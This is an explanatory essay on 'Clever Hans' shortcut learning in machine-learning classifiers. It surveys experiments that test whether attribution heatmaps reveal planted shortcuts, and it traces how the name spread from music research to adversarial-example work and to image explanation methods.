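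*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the test's result can still depend on how the weights are randomised. Researchers now tend to give the test a more modest role. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, which proposes new attribution methods, uses it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges Binder and colleagues' objections.

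A method that passes may still miss shortcuts, because its map can respond to a model's weights without showing that the model relies on a tag.

### Planting a shortcut that people can see

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in their training data on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

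Researchers compared the heatmaps from 15 methods with a mask that put all the importance on the background and none on the animal. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. The researchers also used an adjusted mask, weighted by each method's own map of the background without the animal. With this mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the two that had scored lowest with the plain mask scored highest.

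Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could identify this shortcut. The results with the plain mask support that conclusion for most of the methods. The results with the adjusted mask are weak evidence, because an edge detector would probably score well too, since a bamboo forest has the same edges with or without a dog in front of it.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model. Depending on the attribution method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants said the second model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because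 those models gave wrong answers. A model with a shortcut often gives right answers, so judging it by its answers would miss the shortcut.

Researchers have adapted the planting design to other kinds of data. For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol that inserts known words as shortcuts, verifies that the model uses them, and checks whether attribution methods rank those words near the top. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs at random points in recordings of speech labelled "happy". The model's AUC for that class rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which suggests it had learned to use the coughs.

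### Tags and blurs

The most useful of these experiments separates shortcuts the user already suspects from those the user does not. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs, in one class at a time. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on every image of a child who had not reached puberty.

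The researchers first checked that the models had learned the shortcut, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done by adding a tag to a picture of a car. They added the planted feature to pictures that a model had assigned to other classes, then counted how many moved to the class paired with that feature. They classed a model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% moved, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved for each of the three features.

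The table shows the range of similarity scores across four attribution methods and three datasets. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut model's map and a mask of the shortcut | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Shortcut model and sound model, on pictures with the shortcut | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |
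| Shortcut model and sound model, on pictures without it | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |

The top row covers a user who suspects the right feature and looks at pictures that contain it. The methods did reasonably well with the tag and badly with the blur. The appendix also lists scores between 0.49 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison with blurred hand X-rays, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But the general result agrees with a 2021 study cited in the paper, which found attribution methods ineffective for artifacts that are hard to see.

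A tag is an easy shortcut to spot on an explanation map because its pixels lie together, away from the object, and a viewer can read it. A blurred background is harder to spot because it covers most of the picture and has few sharp edges for a gradient to pick up. Even a map that highlights the background doesn't show that the classifier relied on the blur rather than something else there.

A tint is even harder for an explanation to reveal, because it also covers the object. If a model uses only the average amount of red in a picture of 10,000 pixels, each pixel's gradient is 0.0001 and the gradient map is uniform. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values makes the reddest pixels stand out. If the object's pixels have a red value of 0.9 and the background's 0.3, the object gets three times the score per pixel, although the model doesn't use its shape. Texture causes a similar problem,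 as with the wool that the Fisher vector classifier used to recognise sheep.

### Readers who don't know what to look for

The bottom row of the table represents a user who has never thought of tags and looks only at ordinary pictures. If a shortcut model and a sound model give similar maps there, the maps won't alert the user to the shortcut. Guided Backpropagation's maps were fairly similar, with scores of at least 0.64. The other three methods scored between 0.22 and 0.42, so their maps differed.

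Adebayo and colleagues still concluded that the methods failed to reveal an unknown shortcut. The table alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show how much the maps of two sound models would differ if they had started from different random weights. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a low score reflects the shortcut or just noise. But even a difference caused by the shortcut would be of little help to a user, who normally has only one model and can't compare its maps with those of a sound one.

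Their study with 200 people tests the practical question more directly. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Some received an explicit warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. They saw either no explanation or one of three kinds. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from noisy copies of a picture. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user has chosen, such as a tag or floppy ears. Influence functions list the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5:

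| Explanation | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who received both a warning and TCAV explanations gave the shortcut model a median rating below the midpoint of the scale. TCAV requires someone to name the concept to test, so these explanations also gave participants the strongest hint about the shortcut.

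The explanations still helped somewhat without a warning. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the shortcut model's median from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, so people became less sure of the faulty model but did not reject it. This result is much less favourable to explanations than that of the husky and wolf study, whose participants all knew about spurious correlations and saw hand-picked photos.

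Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that heatmaps contain more information than people can see in them. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, on simple pictures of shapes. They also trained a separate classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network had produced it. On heatmaps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise spread over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing.

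Even without the shortcut, a stripe, it was right 90% of the time on shapes from the class that had appeared with the stripe in training. This was probably because the networks still responded to the place where the stripe should have been.

This shows that heatmaps can contain traces of an unseen shortcut. It does less to solve the practical problem, because the classifier was trained using 70 networks with exactly the shortcut it was meant to detect. A developer who could train such a detector would already know what to remove. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people often can't perceive the information and recommend research into ways to extract it.

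### Sound models with suspicious heatmaps

An explanation map can also highlight a tag that has little effect on the model's answers. In the 2022 experiments, adding the tag rarely changed the sound models' answers, yet their maps of tagged pictures had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the mask of the tag. For the dog photos, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better in the sound model (0.76) than in the model that relied on it (0.71), so anyone who judged the two models by those maps could easily have rejected the wrong one.

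Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, provide the strongest recent evidence of this problem. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, placing a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks trained with the watermark mostly on dogs had learned it as a shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common in both classes.

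The researchers then tested all the networks on the same pictures, with and without the watermark. They used five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study, to measure the importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole picture. In each condition, adding the watermark roughly doubled this relative importance. The watermark's presence in a test picture accounted for 45 to 67% of the variation in the measure, while its role during training, as a shortcut or as a mark equally common in both classes, accounted for only 2 to 3%. Networks trained without any watermarks had the highest scores.

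The explanations also depended on how brightness was encoded. When the researchers stored the same pictures with low numbers for bright pixels, the networks were about as accurate as before. But under LRP's epsilon rule, the watermark now lowered the area's importance instead of raising it, as expected, since the rule is close to multiplying gradients by pixel values. The alpha-beta rule still gave the watermark extra importance.

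Clark and colleagues argue that the horse heatmap may have highlighted the tag because it was conspicuous, and that the tag may have been a shortcut only by coincidence. This is a serious objection to treating the heatmap as proof, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the edits, which changed the classifier's answer. Conspicuousness also can't easily explain why the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the tag while the neural network's heatmap of the same photo did not, although the two heatmaps used different LRP rules.

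The experiment is limited to one type of network and default settings. The researchers discarded the signs of the scores, which carried most of the information about the model in the 2018 tests. The shortcut was also only moderately useful, and the networks that had learned it still reached an AUC of 0.86 on pictures without watermarks. A network that relied more on the watermark might have produced more distinctive maps. Even so, the differences between the conditions were so small that false alarms look like a bigger problem than they did in 2022.

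### Heatmaps that highlight the object

A heatmap that highlights the object does not guarantee that the model is sound either. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background and a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the label in 50, 80 or 95% of the training pictures. They then trained networks with several kinds of guidance about where the clothing was.

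The heatmaps improved most when training penalised importance outside the clothing, which is close to what Ross and colleagues had done, or rewarded maps that matched the clothing's outline. The share of importance on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points on pictures where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Training on copies that showed only the clothing improved the heatmaps less but raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points.

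The researchers tested what the networks used by showing them pictures that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training on the cut-out clothing reduced reliance on the corner square, and on backgrounds when these were strong shortcuts. It worked less well for the tint, because a tinted shirt is still tinted after it is cut out.

In one case, a combination of the methods made a network less dependent on the corner square and moved its heatmaps onto the clothing. But when the researchers altered the highlighted areas, the new maps predicted the effect on the output less well than the old ones. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had changed more than the network's behaviour. The original maps may have looked worse but been more accurate, because they showed a square that the network used.

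Concept-based explanations can mislead in a similar way. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the strength of a planted shortcut and measured how much importance different methods gave to real features of faces. That importance should fall as a model relies more on the shortcut, but with one concept-based method it rose. It was highest when the shortcut was always present in training and accuracy on clean pictures had collapsed.

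### Looking beyond single heatmaps

Several methods look for unknown shortcuts across a whole dataset. SpRAy does this by clustering heatmaps, but Delzer and Bender found that it had trouble with complex features and very rare groups. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three models. This tests many pictures and gives users a comparison they lack when they have only a single heatmap. But the method requires training suitable models to compare, and its fixed blocks are better suited to shortcuts in one part of a picture, such as a tag, than to those spread across it, such as a tint.

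Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction back to specific regions of specific training pictures. They report that this exposed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution methods had missed. A user could start from a wrong answer, without already suspecting a tag, and find that the training pictures responsible for it all had something in the same corner. A blur or tint isn't confined to one region, so this approach may have as much difficulty with diffuse shortcuts as an ordinary heatmap does.

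## How the Clever Hans name and the heatmap audit spread

Music researchers adopted the horse's name before image researchers did. In October 2014, Bob Sturm, who studied software that labels recordings by genre or rhythm, wrote to an online discussion group because his recent talk about "horses" had confused many people. In *On horses in MIR* (music information retrieval), Sturm (2014) defined a "horse" as a system that appears capable of a remarkable human feat but works "by using irrelevant characteristics (confounds)". He meant the word as a nod to Clever Hans, not as an insult, and added that a "horse" could still be good enough for some purposes.

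In *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, Sturm (2014) modelled two experiments on those with Hans and used them to test three systems. All three had excellent scores but did not use musical knowledge.

Sturm's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* describes a system that recognised seven rhythms with 88% accuracy. Rhythm and tempo were strongly correlated in its dataset, so a system that only estimated the tempo could score well. When Sturm slightly changed the tempo of the test recordings, the system did no better than chance.

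Suppose the waltzes in a collection run at 90 beats a minute and the rumbas at 100, and a system classifies anything above 95 as a rumba. Playing a waltz 10% faster raises its tempo to 99, so the system labels it a rumba, although a listener still hears three beats to the bar.

Sturm tested another system, which recognised ten genres with 82% accuracy, by generating random compositions and keeping those that the system confidently assigned to a genre. Listeners could not recognise any of the assigned genres. This is weaker evidence than the tempo test, because random compositions are unlike anything in the training data, so a system that had learned something about real disco might still misjudge them.

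In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) argued that a high score shows only that a system has learned something, and that finding out what it learned takes controlled experiments. Sturm also asked whether years of rising scores in the field had been progress.

None of these tests used a heatmap, and a heatmap would probably not have revealed the reliance on tempo. Tempo belongs to the whole recording, much as a tint belongs to a whole photo, so no single part stands out. But the tests also have limits, since someone has to suspect tempo before changing it. Rodríguez-Algarra (2019) notes in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions* that changing the recordings cannot control every factor. Software can speed up a song, for example, but the artist stays the same.

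### From music to adversarial examples

In 2016, Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and Ryan Sheatsley used the name for a different problem. Their software library, cleverhans, measures how vulnerable a model is to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that an attacker has calculated to make the model answer wrongly. In a well-known case, faint noise makes a network label a photo of a panda as a gibbon.

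The library's documentation credits the name to Sturm's talk and 2014 paper. It calls Hans a metaphor for systems that score highly on test data resembling their training data but "do not actually understand the underlying task". *Breaking things is easy* (Papernot and Goodfellow, 2016) then launched a Clever Hans blog about attacks on machine learning, including tampering with training data and extracting private information from a model.

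Applying the name to adversarial attacks stretched the comparison. Hans's cue was present in every ordinary test, just as the copyright tag was present in the benchmark's test photos. The noise an attacker adds does not occur in ordinary data, and a model can be vulnerable to it without relying on any tag or header. The two faults are similar mainly because held-out accuracy does not reveal either of them.

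Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* also used Hans to introduce adversarial examples to general readers. In its version, the horse usually stopped tapping when his trainer and the crowd began to cheer, a much more obvious cue than the slight head movements Pfungst identified.

The 2016 paper on LIME and the 2017 paper by Ross and colleagues described models that were right for the wrong reasons, but neither used the name "Clever Hans".

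### The 2019 paper and its reception

Lapuschkin and colleagues tied the name to explanation methods by putting "Clever Hans predictors" in the title of their 2019 paper. They borrowed the term "Clever Hans phenomenon" from psychology, citing Pfungst, and used it to mean reliance on spurious correlations. The published article does not cite Sturm's 2014 paper. It cites the LIME paper only as one of several works on explaining predictions and never mentions the husky classifier.

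Later writers discussed the two cases together. Delzer and Bender, for instance, give the copyright tag and the snow as popular examples in the same sentence. This pairing obscures the fact that the copyright tag fault arose by accident, while researchers planted the snow fault for a demonstration.

The press releases included an estimate that the paper does not contain. Bernstein Network's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) quotes Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the researchers, who thought it conceivable that "as many as half of the AI systems currently in use" relied on Clever Hans strategies. The Singapore University of Technology and Design's version, *How intelligent is artificial intelligence?* (2019), gives the figure as "about half". The paper examined two image classifiers and some game-playing networks, a sample far too small and selective to support a claim about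 all systems in use. Any estimate would also depend on how much a system must rely on a shortcut to be counted.

The releases also differ from the paper on Video Pinball, the game in which a network scored by nudging the table. The paper's discussion lists nudging, along with the tag and the image padding, as an example of "'Clever Hans' strategies or undesired behaviors". The releases present Pinball as an example of a "smart" strategy, and in them Wojciech Samek, another of the researchers, says that the system clearly understood the concept of the game. They omit the researchers' comparison of this behaviour to cheating.

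*Gazing into Clever Hans machines* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019), a two-page commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence, compares the new tools to the way people infer others' intentions from their gaze. It cites Sturm's 2014 paper as well as the papers on LIME and LRP, so it connected the music research with the work on images. The comparison makes heatmaps seem a little more reliable than they are, because observers can usually agree on where a person is looking, while two attribution methods can give quite different maps of the same prediction.

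### Heatmaps and other ways of finding shortcuts

There is some support for the view that these cases made attribution the standard way to find shortcuts. Delzer and Bender write that audits with explanation methods have "repeatedly uncovered non-obvious failure modes" in accurate models, and that methods for evaluating model behaviour are now well established and commonly used. The tools are also easy to obtain, since Lapuschkin and colleagues published code for LRP and LIME's code is public. The original LIME paper has thousands of citations.

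But citations and downloads are poor measures of how often developers check a model this way. Many papers cite LIME only to improve it or compare it with other methods. Delzer and Bender work at the Technical University of Berlin, where some of LRP's developers were based, so their judgement may partly reflect the habits of their field.

Their account of the pneumonia study also overstates the evidence. They write that the model based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in the X-rays, but the maps that highlighted such markers came from a network trained for a task other than detecting pneumonia.

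In *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) give attribution a smaller role, listing it as one of seven ways to detect shortcuts, alongside tests on new kinds of data, comparisons between subgroups and checks for correlations in the dataset. They also warn that Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP (a method that divides a prediction among the input features) often fail to reveal what a model has learned from spurious features.

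Some of the clearest findings from these years did not need attribution methods. Another approach is to give a model only part of the input. In visual question answering, where a model normally receives a photo and a question about it, *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* (Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan, 2019) reports that "blind" models, which see only the question, reach relatively high accuracy. For example, if the answer to 80% of the questions that begin "Is there a" is "yes", a model can get 80% of them right by always answering "yes".

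This shows that the dataset allows a shortcut, but not that a model with access to the photo uses it. Researchers can check this by changing the test data. Kafle and colleagues describe VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and testing. In the example above, if only 20% of the test answers were "yes", the accuracy of the model that always answers "yes" would fall to 20%. Existing models did poorly on VQA-CP, and they gave the common training answers even more often than those answers appeared in the training data.

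A heatmap of the photo could easily fail to show this problem. For the question "Is there a dog?", it might highlight a dog even though the model would have answered "yes" anyway.

*Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* (Raimondi, Passemiers and colleagues, 2021) used the name Clever Hans without any heatmaps. It examined tools that sort genetic variants in tumours into drivers, which help the cancer grow, and passengers, which do not. In the usual datasets, the drivers lie in a few well-known genes, while the passengers are spread over thousands. A tool can therefore score well by recognising the gene, regardless of what the variant does.

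The researchers wrote a deliberately crude rule that labels a variant a driver if its gene contains at least one driver in the dataset. They then built a new dataset of 4,093 variants in 153 genes, each with both drivers and passengers. The table gives the AUC for the rule and some of the tools:

| Predictor | Usual kind of dataset | Genes with both kinds of variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crude gene rule | 0.981 | 0.500 |
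| CHASMplus (made for cancer) | 0.943 | 0.723 |
| FATHMM (made for cancer) | 0.910 | 0.691 |
| ParsSNP (made for cancer) | 0.869 | 0.594 |
| CADD (general-purpose) | 0.737 | 0.636 |

The crude rule beat every real tool on the usual dataset but was no better than guessing on the new one. It uses the dataset's own labels, so nobody could apply it to unknown variants, but it shows how much of the task can be solved by knowing only the gene.

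Raimondi and colleagues also measured the shortcut in the data without running any predictor, using the ratio

H(label | gene) / H(label)

H(label) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the labels, and H(label | gene) is the uncertainty that remains once the gene's status is known. If the ratio H(label | gene) / H(label) is 0, the gene's status determines the label, and if it is 1, the gene's status gives no information about the label. The ratio was between 0.24 and 0.33 for three datasets of the usual kind and 1 for the new dataset.

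Five of the six tools made for cancer lost between 14 and 28 points of AUC on the new dataset, while the five general-purpose tools lost between 6 and 12. This fits the explanation that the cancer tools had learned to recognise genes. However, the general-purpose tools started closer to 0.5, so they had fewer points to lose.

### Clever Hans audits in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers had extended the search to unsupervised models, which learn from data without labels. Using explanation methods adapted to these models, they found that Clever Hans effects were widespread there too, and traced many of them to the models' built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others. These faults may matter more than those of a single classifier, because developers build many applications on the same unsupervised model. The diagnostic tools are still immature, and Pathak and colleagues list a lack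 of validation and high false-positive rates among the tools' weaknesses.

A recent audit of medical speech data relied mainly on removing parts of the input. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, followed up an earlier finding that a classifier could detect Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings. They tested five other datasets by training classifiers on the first second of each recording, the parts without speech, or the whole recording. In most of the datasets, the first second often contained no speech from the participant.

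The table gives their F1 scores for unprocessed audio, using features from a speech model called wav2vec 2.0:

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | First second | Silence only | Full recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
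| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence "frequently matched or exceeded" full recordings across all the datasets, but the results vary considerably by dataset. On MDVR-KCL, unprocessed silence did clearly worse than full recordings with all three kinds of features they tried.

The UCLASS result is a different kind of evidence. Every speaker in that dataset stutters, and the classifier had to identify the recording site, a task for which background noise is a valid clue. The result shows that the recordings contain traces of the site, but it does not show that a classifier for stuttering would use them.

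The depression scores are also hard to interpret because only 66 of the 275 participants had depression. On a test set with the same proportions, a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would have an F1 score of about 0.66, so 0.74 is only a modest improvement. The classifier may have scored no higher with the full recording than with silence because it learned little from either.

TORGO provides the strongest evidence of a shortcut, but it has only 15 speakers, so the test set contained about three. Parts without speech can also include breathing, which dysarthria can affect. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they did not identify the exact source of the cues.

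They used attribution only as a follow-up. For TORGO, it ranked loudness as the most important feature. Because loudness can depend on the position of the microphone, they adjusted the recordings to equal loudness. With the same features, the F1 score for silence was 0.90 before the adjustment and 0.92 after it. Loudness was a plausible shortcut, but enough other cues remained for the classifier to do just as well without it.

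### What the name conveys and where it misleads

Researchers still study this fault under several names. Delzer and Bender complain that work on Clever Hans effects, shortcut learning, simplicity bias, invariant risk minimisation and distributionally robust optimisation has the same goal, but that researchers mostly cite their own community. For example, the 2019 paper does not cite Sturm's.

The names refer to slightly different things, though. Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on features that are easy to learn, is a possible cause of the fault, and distributionally robust optimisation is a remedy. "Clever Hans" describes how the fault looks to an observer, who sees right answers and assumes the wrong ability behind them. The story also suggests a response, because Pfungst found the cue by controlling what the horse could see.

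The name is less helpful as a verdict on a whole system. In the Bernstein Network's release, Müller called such systems "completely useless in practice", whereas for Sturm their usefulness depended on the purpose. Ballroom dances have customary tempos, so a program that arranges records for a dance class could reasonably use tempo, even though it is the wrong evidence for some other tasks.

Words such as "cheating" and "unmasking" also suggest that the model is hiding something. Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix to their preprint that connecting horses with the tag is "completely valid" if judged only by the dataset. The training procedure rewarded that connection, and the problem is that the dataset differs from the situations in which people want to recognise horses.

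The name is also now used very broadly. Pathak and colleagues apply it to trading models that rely on calendar patterns, security software that flags rare internet addresses, and language models that confidently give false answers. A language model's false answer may come from a misleading cue in the prompt or from missing knowledge. In the second case there is no cue like the questioner's head movement, so calling the model a Clever Hans would lead developers to search for the wrong fault.
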